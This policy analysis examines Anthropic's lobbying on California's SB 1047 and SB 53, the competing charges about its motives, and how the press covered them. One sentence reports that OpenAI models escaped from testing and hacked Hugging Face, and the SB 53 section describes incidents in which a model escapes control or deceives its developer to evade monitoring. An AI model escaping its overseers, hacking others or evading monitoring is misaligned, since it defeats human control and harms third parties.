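Anthropic told investors that its lobbying could hurt its own business. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company as saying it had argued for rules that could increase its compliance burden, limit its products or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic also warned that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds for closer scrutiny, and might impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". It planned to keep advocating for such rules, including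 industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI development.

Rules on using AI to build better AI could be expensive for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that this work is its core business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The rules would therefore restrict the activity on which Anthropic has staked its future. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have chosen something less important to its own business.

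The competitors in these warnings may be foreign. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that tighter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let companies in less regulated places develop and grow faster. Sacks raised almost the same concern about China. Tighter regulation could also cause Anthropic to lose ground to Chinese developers while gaining ground on American ones, so its warning doesn't rule out the strategy Sacks described.

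The warnings can't settle the matter, because a rule that "could" raise Anthropic's costs may raise its rivals' costs by more. A company is unlikely to announce that it supports a safety law in order to hurt its competitors, especially if it expects questions about its market power. Stanciuc noted that Anthropic warned of possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. The prospectus still counts modestly against Sacks's charge, because Anthropic told investors its policies might cost them money when it could have stressed the benefits of being the company best prepared for regulation.

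Lansing instead concludes from the same passages that supporting regulation is good publicity and makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. A company can gain in this way even from a law that doesn't burden its competitors. Lansing also argues that Anthropic wants to keep control over what the rules say, which is a different accusation from wanting rules that hurt competitors.

### How reporters covered the October 2025 dispute

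Four news articles on the dispute fit best under *charge and denial*, although two of them contain no denial. Pietsch's item for Bloomberg was a few lines long and gave only Sacks's post. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quoted Clark's essay and described Anthropic's disagreements with the White House, but included no reply from the company to the charge. Both still fit better here than under *motive not discussed* because they reported an accusation about motive.

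The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress was moving slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and that early, moderate rules could prevent the kind of harsh reaction that he thought had held back nuclear power. That last argument is partly commercial, since a company that fears strict regulation later has a reason to support mild regulation now. Nolan's October 2025 article in Fortune reported the exchange among Sacks, Hoffman and Amodei.

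| Article | Label | Did it mention that Sacks was a venture investor? |
|---|---|---|
| Pietsch, Bloomberg | Charge and denial (no reply included) | No |
| Quartz | Charge and denial (no reply included) | Yes, called him a venture capitalist |
| The Decoder | Charge and denial | Yes, called him a venture capitalist |
| Nolan, Fortune | Charge and denial | No |
| Lee, Bloomberg | Opinion, counted separately | Yes, called him a venture capitalist |

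None of the four news articles tested the accusation, though much of the evidence was public. SB 53 was already law, and a reporter could have compared its $500 million threshold with the revenue of the companies it covered. The Decoder mentioned thresholds only as part of Clark's defense. Nolan's article quoted Amodei's statement the day it came out but left out the exemption, his most specific answer to the claim about startups.

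The two news articles that called Sacks a venture capitalist didn't explain why that mattered. A venture firm profits when the startups it invests in grow, so Sacks had a possible financial interest in keeping their costs down, just as Anthropic had one in raising its rivals' costs. His investments don't make his charge false. But Nolan told readers that Hoffman's firm had invested in Anthropic and gave no similar information about Sacks, so readers had a reason to discount Hoffman's defense but not Sacks's accusation.

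## The view that Anthropic's interests make its proposals too weak

Many people who campaign for AI safety laws think Anthropic wants too little regulation, while Sacks thinks it wants too much. These campaigners say the company uses its reputation for caution to settle debates on rules it finds comfortable, and that the public ends up with weaker laws.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, advises state and federal policymakers. In December 2026 he wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about safety legislation, but that people now had to judge the company by its actions, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026). Amodei replied to him with a long post defending the company's lobbying.

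Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the AI policy newsletter Transformer, made the charge more directly in October. He wrote that Anthropic had argued for years that building leading models would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to push for adequate rules. He thought the leaked draft bill showed the company using that influence to protect itself. Mowshowitz, writing about the same draft, accused Anthropic of putting its business interests first. Hashim quotes him as saying that "Anthropic is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than it is concerned about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone.

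The split has since widened. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, signed a joint statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The statement was more about Anthropic's conduct than its lobbying, but it attacked the reputation that gives its lobbying influence. Ten days later, Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) described a bitter break between the company and the movement that had helped create it.

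These critics have interests too. Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm both sponsored SB 1047, so they had reason to think Anthropic's changes damaged it. LawAI advises some of the same kinds of officials that Anthropic lobbies. But none of these groups would save money under a weaker law, as Anthropic might.

### How a company could weaken a law it supports

Critics allege that Anthropic asks for rules that match what it already does, so the resulting laws would change nothing at Anthropic, however much they changed elsewhere. The company's own statements support this part of the criticism. In July 2024 Anthropic compared the safety plans that SB 1047 would require with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had found "a reasonable burden" for companies able to train such models. When the company backed SB 53 a year later, Amodei said that it had tested its models while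 growing fast and making a profit, so other large companies could do the same, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In the November 2026 essay on pacing AI development, Amodei followed the legislative proposals with a section on the steps Anthropic had already taken toward them.

A company that sincerely wanted to raise standards might also lobby for laws requiring what it already does, since trying a practice first shows that it works. Such a law would also stop the company from abandoning the practice later, but only if it fixed what the practice must contain. In 2024 Anthropic proposed that the state should not prescribe or enforce the contents of a developer's plan. Under that proposal, a developer could delete a promise from its plan and still comply. Anthropic has since deleted its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally.

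Critics also say that Anthropic's proposals would remove enforcement powers the government could use against it. This complaint dates from the summer of 2024, when the company asked California legislators to narrow pre-harm enforcement in SB 1047 and drop the agency the bill would have created. Soon after Anthropic's letter to legislators became public, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, went through it point by point. The author argued that the state's power to sue over an inadequate safety plan was the bill's main way of preventing a catastrophe, and that a company mainly worried about irreversible disasters would have kept that power, along with reproducible tests and broad protection for whistleblowers. The author was unsure, though, whether the original bill would do more good than harm.

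One reader argued that liability has limits as a deterrent. A developer with $5 billion could pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would make it careful. If its model contributed to a $400 billion disaster, it could pay only 1.25% of the damage. The reader wanted penalties for creating the risk, like those that nuclear plants pay for unsafe practices even when nothing goes wrong. Another reader thought Anthropic's position was inconsistent with its own forecasts. If very powerful AI was two or three years away, the state needed to start building an agency immediately, because that would also take two or three years.

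Anthropic answered in 2024 that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so an agency might enforce the wrong ones. Its other lobbying also suggests that it wasn't simply trying to escape enforcement. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company lobbied members of Congress to vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. According to AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, Anthropic also lobbied against an Illinois bill, backed by OpenAI, that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. AI Directory is a weak source, but the position is consistent with Anthropic's preference for liability in 2024.

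A wish to limit the government's powers doesn't have to come from greed. Hashim himself described the leaked draft as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Whatever the motive, limits that make it harder for an official to stop Anthropic also make it harder to stop a reckless developer.

Finally, the critics say that Anthropic's endorsement makes a weak bill look sufficient. Few legislators can judge a technical bill, so they look at who supports it. If the developer best known for caution calls a bill good, they can vote for it and move on, and opponents of a stricter bill can quote the endorsement. Hashim thought the leaked draft could have this effect nationally. Public concern had created an opening for strong legislation, he wrote, and Anthropic's bill "could slam it shut".

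The states offer a partial test, and so far modest laws have not blocked stronger ones. In July 2026, about nine months after California's SB 53 became law, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring outside safety audits. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. That request had little to do with Anthropic's strategy. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it came after OpenAI's own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

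In May, Hashim had argued in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that each new state law strengthens safety advocates' position in Washington. This fits with his later warning, because a state law leaves other states free to go further, while under a federal ceiling only Congress can tighten the rules. An endorsement is therefore much riskier when the bill overrides state law. Anthropic has a reason to accept such a bill, since Amodei wrote in October 2025 that the company would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws.

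### Why this is the opposite of the capture charge

Amodei's December post answered someone who thought Anthropic's proposals were too weak. Within a day it had nearly 1.9 million views and many complaints that he was asking for too much. One user, Alexey Fateev, asked why the head of a private company was designing American laws and accused him of seeking control over who could develop AI. Others said he wanted strict rules to suppress open-source models.

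Both charges can be true, though they seem to contradict each other, if complying with a law costs other companies a lot and Anthropic little. In a hypothetical example, experts think developers should run ten safety tests on every model, but Anthropic runs six and its rivals run four.

| Tests the law requires | New tests for Anthropic | New tests for each rival | Recommended tests the law leaves out |
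|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Suppose Anthropic already runs six tests, its rivals run four, and the public needs ten. If Anthropic lobbies for a law requiring six, Sacks can correctly say that it is making its rivals pay for two more tests while paying for none itself, and Bullock can correctly say that the law leaves out four tests the public needs. If the rivals already run six, only Bullock's objection applies. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it described its largest rivals as being in roughly this position.

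A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have no reason to support a law requiring more than six tests. A ten-test law would make each rival add two more tests than Anthropic, just as a six-test law would, but Anthropic would also have to pay for four new tests. A company trying to protect itself would also stop at six, and so would a company trying to prevent catastrophes if six was the most that could pass. Anthropic's support for a six-test law therefore can't show which of these motives it has. Its response to a seven-test bill with a real chance of passing would be much better evidence.

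### Amodei's reply and the evidence that would settle it

Amodei's general reply is that bills that are too demanding fail and make later bills harder to pass. In 凤凰网's translation of the December post, he wrote that safety advocates had pushed too strong a version of SB 1047 and turned it into a fight between political camps on social media. He thinks they unintentionally strengthened the coalition against regulation, which Anthropic then spent much of 2025 and 2026 resisting.

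SB 1047 gives some support to the claim about failure. Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's amendments, and in August 2024 Anthropic told Newsom that the bill was now "halfway" between Anthropic's version and the original. Newsom vetoed it anyway, so the original would probably have failed too. But compromise didn't secure a law either. The claim that the fight hardened the opposition is more speculative, because AI companies and their investors had billions of dollars at stake and could have organized against regulation even without the fight over SB 1047.

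The critics and Amodei mostly disagree about what could have passed. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei wrote of SB 53's strength that "we were not the limiting factor". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill, and that it lost safety and liability provisions. Both sides can accept that. The best evidence would be dated drafts and every company's letters to the bill's author, which would show whether Anthropic asked for cuts that no other company was demanding. If it did, it could not easily defend those cuts as politically necessary.

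Massachusetts has considered a bill that would make big AI developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic broke with other large technology companies over the bill, and Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where the company has pushed for laws stronger than SB 53. This is good evidence against the critics, because a company that wanted weak rules could have stayed quiet and let its competitors defeat the bill. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic already admits outside evaluators voluntarily. Support for a duty that Anthropic doesn't yet meet would be stronger evidence.

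The table shows what each view predicts in the four policy fights. The critics and Sacks developed their views while watching some of these events, so a failed prediction should count for more than a successful one. Chip controls are the least useful test of the view that Anthropic's interests make its proposals too weak, because they mostly restrict other companies and Anthropic could support strict ones with little harm to itself.

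| Policy fight | If Anthropic lobbies for safety | If it lobbies to burden rivals | If its interests make its proposals too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | It keeps the parts most likely to prevent a catastrophe, gives up others only to win votes, and backs the result | It keeps duties that it already meets and rivals don't, and wants them to cover smaller developers | It cuts enforcement even where no vote depends on it, and gives the result lukewarm support |
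| SB 53 and later state laws | It asks for more than legislators pass, then backs stricter bills, including ones that require new work from Anthropic | It resists exemptions for smaller developers and favors fixed costs that large companies can absorb | It endorses a bill once the duties match its own practice, and resists bills that go further |
| Federal override of state laws | It opposes any override without a stronger federal standard, and wants states to be free to exceed that standard | It defends differing state laws, which are hardest for small developers to follow, or seeks a federal license that newcomers struggle to get | It accepts a ceiling on state laws in return for a modest federal standard |
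| Chip exports to China | It supports strict controls even when they cost it money or anger its suppliers | It wants controls that hold back competing Chinese developers but leave its own supply of chips alone | It supports strict controls on other companies' chips, but objects when the government restricts its own models |

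## California's SB 1047 and the 2024 amendments

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. By 3 July legislators had amended the bill eight times, and the Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. Anthropic's letter of 23 July responded to the 3 July text.

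### What the bill required before Anthropic's letter

The bill applied to "covered models", those that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described them as so advanced that none were yet known to exist.

The 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, before it began training a model. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks, or crimes committed autonomously by a model, that killed many people or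 did at least $500 million of damage; or something comparably grave. The developer also had to describe its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and be able to shut the model down. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

The attorney general could sue over any violation of these duties, even before harm occurred, and seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum fines were $10 million and $30 million. A court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already done harm or posed an imminent threat.

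A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue safety guidance that developers had to consider, and would charge fees to cover its costs. It would reset the computing threshold every year from 2027, but could not change the $100 million figure. Developers would send it a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury and report safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Independent audits would begin in 2028.

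The bill also required companies that rent out computing power to identify any customer who bought enough to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's models. It required both these companies and developers to publish uniform prices. It also barred retaliation against employees who reported a dangerous model to the state, even if their employer had broken no law.

The committee's analysis called these requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill.

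### Anthropic's July letter

Anthropic wanted to replace most of this enforcement with deterrence, by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and holding them liable for catastrophes. Under its proposal, the state could penalize a developer before a catastrophe only for failing to publish or follow its framework, lying about it, or creating an imminent risk.

Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model and publishes a framework that has no test of whether the model can help with biological weapons. Under the 3 July text, the attorney general could sue over the missing test and seek up to $20 million. Under Anthropic's proposal, the state could act on the omission only if a catastrophe was imminent. If someone then used the model in an attack, the victims could sue and cite the missing test as evidence of carelessness.

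If two developers skipped the same test but only one had promised it in its framework, Anthropic's proposal would have let the state immediately penalize only the one that made the promise. The proposal therefore gave developers a short-term reason to promise little, and relied on their fear of a later lawsuit to make them promise more. Amodei accepted part of this point a month later. He wrote that if the law required only openness, "companies can declare very weak safety and security practices", so it also needed stronger incentives.

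Anthropic cited its own experience to argue that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, yet the first product launch under it exposed many ambiguities. The company also thought deterrence would appeal to honest skeptics, who could ignore risks they didn't believe in and face liability if they were wrong.

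The 3 July text already let developers choose their own tests. The dispute was over whether the state could judge those tests inadequate before a disaster, or whether only a court could do so afterward.

### What the Legislature changed

On 15 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed an amended bill. The table compares eleven of Anthropic's requests with the final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which both houses passed at the end of the month.

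None of the requests would have helped Anthropic alone. Those labeled "Own burden lower" would mainly have helped Anthropic and the few rivals able to train covered models. Those labeled "Everyone's burden lower" would also, or mainly, have helped other companies, such as cloud providers. Those labeled "Duty kept" left Anthropic with an obligation.

| Anthropic's request | August text | Effect of the request |
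|---|---|---|
| Limit penalties before harm to missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the state can seek an injunction over any violation | Own burden lower |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly adopted: the division goes, but an existing agency takes over its main duties | Everyone's burden lower |
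| Drop uniform pricing for models and computing power | Adopted | Everyone's burden lower |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Rejected | Everyone's burden lower |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of the framework | Rejected | Own burden lower |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | Rejected | Own burden lower |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | Adopted | Own burden lower |
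| Relax the rule that outsiders must be able to repeat a developer's tests | Partly adopted: the rule applies before release instead of before training | Own burden lower |
| Exempt anyone who modifies a covered model for less than $10 million or 10% of its original cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: the limit is $10 million | Everyone's burden lower |
| Make developers publish their frameworks, with redactions | Adopted, and the attorney general can demand the full version | Duty kept |
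| Count the quality of a framework when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care | Adopted | Duty kept |

Legislators adopted four of these requests, partly adopted four and rejected three, which fits Anthropic's description of the result as "halfway".

The Legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state penalize a developer that published no framework or lied about the one it had. Under the August text, a court could order such a developer to comply but could fine it only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Any injury or property damage counted as harm, even if it wasn't catastrophic. Existing law on false documents still applied to what developers told the state.

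On paper, the August amendments expanded the state's power to obtain injunctions by dropping a condition in the 3 July text, which allowed them only for models that had done harm or posed an imminent threat. Calvin, then a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, pointed out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts already grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury.

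Legislators also strengthened the bill in ways that Anthropic's letter had not requested. They moved the start of independent audits from 2028 to 2026 and required the state to write binding rules for auditors. They expanded the Board of Frontier Models, which the 3 July text had created to supervise the division, from five members to nine, adding seats for experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. But they also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, which is easier to meet.

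Two of the requests would have helped Anthropic's investors. Nidumolu noted in the Reuters report *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs* that Amazon and Alphabet backed the company. Both rent out computing power, so the bill would have required them to check customers and publish uniform prices. Anthropic argued that the customer checks duplicated federal rules and that the pricing rule had nothing to do with catastrophes. Those objections are reasonable, and nothing in the public record shows that the investors asked for the changes, but Anthropic didn't mention its investors when it requested them.

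The request on whistleblowers is harder to defend as a way of winning votes. SB 1047 protected an engineer who believed a model could help terrorists and told the attorney general, even if the company had followed its framework exactly. Anthropic's wording would have removed that protection from the bill, though general labor law might still have protected the engineer. Anthropic feared that broad protection would encourage leaks of intellectual property. The longer reporting deadline was easier to justify, because a team dealing with an incident has little time for paperwork. SB 53 later adopted the 15-day deadline, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

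Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic had objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was too low. In July 2024 the company asked for a state agency to have the power to raise the threshold later. Neither of its two letters objected to starting at $100 million, though Anthropic may have objected in private.

### The August letter

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". In the letter, Anthropic (2024) named three benefits. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and be honest about them, liability would encourage them to prevent misuse of their models, and both measures would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. The company noted that some developers still had no framework and that nothing stopped developers from making misleading statements about their tests.

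Anthropic still objected to the injunctions, the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules. It also worried that auditors, following a state agency's rules, would bring back the detailed supervision it had opposed in July. But it thought these burdens were "likely to be manageable" if the state applied the law judiciously.

In the letter, Amodei listed the bill's pros and cons to help inform Newsom's decision, but he did not ask the governor to sign it. He devoted much of the rest to principles for regulating AI whether or not SB 1047 became law. His assessment was favorable, but well short of the endorsement Anthropic gave SB 53 a year later.

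Amodei also wrote that detailed rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew which practices worked. He kept to that schedule, calling for mandatory testing in June 2026, less than two years later. If Anthropic had cited the immature science only as an excuse, it would have had little reason to drop that argument when it did.

### The opposition and the veto

Anthropic hoped a narrower bill would win wider support, but it mostly did not. OpenAI came out against the bill after the amendments, arguing that the federal government should regulate AI. Senator Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). If OpenAI had no complaint about particular provisions, changing them could not have won its support.

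Business groups also had broader objections. The day after Amodei wrote to Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged a veto, arguing that the bill was premature, would duplicate federal work and could discourage small businesses from using open-source models (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Google and Meta had also sent Wiener letters of concern. On the day the committee amended the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Elon Musk was the main exception, announcing his support in the last week of August.

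The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15 on 28 August, according to Senator Wiener's office (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*). The Senate approved the amended version the next day.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than their risks. Small, specialized models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence, and cited work already under way at federal and state agencies. He opened with California's economic stake in the industry, as the home of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

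Mowshowitz argued on his blog, thezvi, that Newsom had it backward, because if a developer builds a dangerous general model, rules about how people may use it will be almost impossible to enforce. Wiener complained that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to change the bill, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

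### Did the amendments rescue the bill or weaken it?

In his December 2026 post, as 凤凰网 reported it, Amodei says he believed the bill needed at least one large AI company to stay neutral, so during the negotiations he wrote several alternative designs for it himself and discussed them with Wiener and his staff. By his account, Anthropic's lawyers turned one design into formal amendments, and he wrote most of the letter sent to the Legislature, although Hank Dempsey, the company's state policy lead, signed it. He also says he called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position.

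The 2024 documents support part of this account. The July letter presented the amendments as a way to broaden support, so Amodei didn't invent that purpose afterward. Wiener confirmed that he had accepted amendments to address the concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry".

The post makes Anthropic sound more like a mediator than it was. In July 2024 the company wrote that it would not support the bill as it stood, and argued at length that letting the state enforce the law before any harm occurred was a bad idea in itself. Wiener also treated Anthropic as one of the objectors. Amodei may have been trying to save the bill from industry opposition, as he claimed, but Anthropic was part of that opposition, and some of its demands, such as the narrower whistleblower rules, had no obvious connection to winning votes.

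The bill's sponsors still supported it after the amendments. Calvin wrote in an August overview that limiting fines to cases of harm or imminent threat still protected public safety, and all three sponsoring groups urged or welcomed the bill's passage and condemned the veto. Calvin has since become one of Anthropic's critics, so his approval at the time carries some weight. But sponsors have reason to praise whatever bill they have left, and Calvin wrote the overview to persuade wavering legislators and the public. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that regretted the looser liability, reported, citing TechCrunch, that the bill's basic framework was "still intact".

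Some opponents thought the changes were too small. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance" and said they did little for universities and open-source developers. He suggested that legislators were appeasing a couple of leading AI companies.

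The amendments weakened the bill in the way that matters most to critics who want the state to act early, because a developer with a poor framework no longer risked a fine until the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The loss was smaller than it looks, because the original fine was modest. The $10 million maximum was a tenth of the cost of training a $100 million model, and a company might have accepted that to release a model sooner. The threat of a lawsuit would still have given the attorney general a way to demand better tests, which is probably worth more than the money. Public frameworks and earlier audits made up for some of the loss, since outsiders could have spotted a poor framework before a disaster.

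Newsom vetoed the bill despite the amendments, and his stated reasons suggest that they couldn't have changed his decision. He objected that the bill covered too few kinds of models. Anthropic never proposed dropping the size and cost thresholds, and its proposed change would have let the state raise them, so the bill would have covered fewer models. Newsom also wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", but Anthropic's plan would have delayed most penalties until after a catastrophe. If he meant what he wrote, he disagreed with Anthropic's version at least as much as with the original.

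Newsom may not have meant the reason he gave for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the veto on the "enduring power and influence" of the technology industry. If she was right, only winning over the industry could have saved the bill, which supports Amodei's strategy. But Newsom vetoed it even though, by late August, Anthropic was slightly better than neutral and Musk, who owned xAI, was in favor. A bill may need at least one large company not to oppose it, but that doesn't guarantee the governor will sign it.

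Nobody can check most of what happened in private. Amodei has not published his alternative designs, and neither he nor Newsom has published a record of their call, so outsiders can't tell whether Amodei urged the governor to sign or only repeated the letter's careful wording. The difference matters because a company that wanted the bill to become law would have said so at that point. Nobody can show what would have happened to the original bill either, because the Assembly never voted on the tougher text, though the Senate had easily passed an earlier version.

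Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 counts most clearly against the view that it wanted to burden smaller rivals, judging by what each view of its motives predicts. It asked for a higher threshold in future and an exemption for smaller companies that modify other developers' models. The evidence on the other two views is mixed. Anthropic's proposals kept two duties that would bind the company, publication and liability, and would have penalized dishonesty more firmly than the final bill did. But Anthropic also tried to cut protections whose removal won no known votes, and then gave the resulting bill only lukewarm support. It seems to have wanted a safety law that would be comfortable for it.

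### How reporters covered the two letters

The Los Angeles Times reported on 16 August that Anthropic had signaled it could support the bill with changes, and described the company's proposal to punish companies after they cause catastrophes rather than intervene before harm occurs. The article didn't explain why Anthropic wanted this, so it belongs under *motive not discussed*. The headline mentioned neither Anthropic nor its position. The newspaper noted that some people believed the amendments weakened the bill, while a political scientist thought they might help it pass.

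Two articles on the August letter fit *company's reason only*. Nidumolu's report for Reuters quoted Amodei's assessment and his explanation that the amendments had eased Anthropic's worries about innovation. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* described at length the pros and cons he listed. Both mentioned that Amazon and Alphabet backed Anthropic, but neither connected this to the rules on cloud providers. A reporter could have made the connection by comparing the July letter with the bill.

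| Article | Letter | Position in the headline | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | July | None given | Motive not discussed |
| Nidumolu, Reuters | August | Benefits "likely outweigh costs" | Company's reason only |
| Campus Technology | August | "Cautious support" | Company's reason only |

Reuters stayed closest to Anthropic's position by quoting the company. "Cautious support" fairly describes the tone of the August letter, but it suggests an endorsement that Amodei never gave. Fortune (2024) used a similar phrase in a report on the Assembly vote, and mentioned Anthropic's reputation for being "safety-oriented" in the same sentence. No headline about either letter called Anthropic an opponent, although the company began its July letter by refusing to support the bill in its current form.

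Headlines about the amendments gave Anthropic a larger role but differed in how they described the changes. Zeff (2024), in TechCrunch's *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, presented them as a retreat made on Anthropic's advice. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* described them neutrally. Silicon Republic also reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This was an overstatement, because the state could still seek injunctions over any violation, and fines for an imminent threat or for harm far smaller than a catastrophe.

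## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts how California should govern frontier AI. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", and in July 2025 Senator Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill he had already introduced, to focus on disclosure requirements. The rewritten bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but it did not ban the release of dangerous models or create new liability for catastrophes. Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode, sponsored SB 53 along with the Secure AI Project, according to the Senate analysis published by the California Legislature (2025).

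The Senate passed an early version 37–0, and legislators amended the bill again on 5 September, removing the audits. Anthropic endorsed it three days later. On 13 September the Senate approved the final text 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model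 helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

Every large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them, so a company that runs only nine of ten promised tests breaks the law even though it would have complied by promising and running one weak test. A company that significantly changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

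A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Smaller developers must report basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

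All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

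The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. They can report a substantial danger to the public even if the company has broken no law. This protection is broader than Anthropic wanted in 2024, but SB 1047 would have covered more kinds of employees. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, with monthly updates on the company's response.

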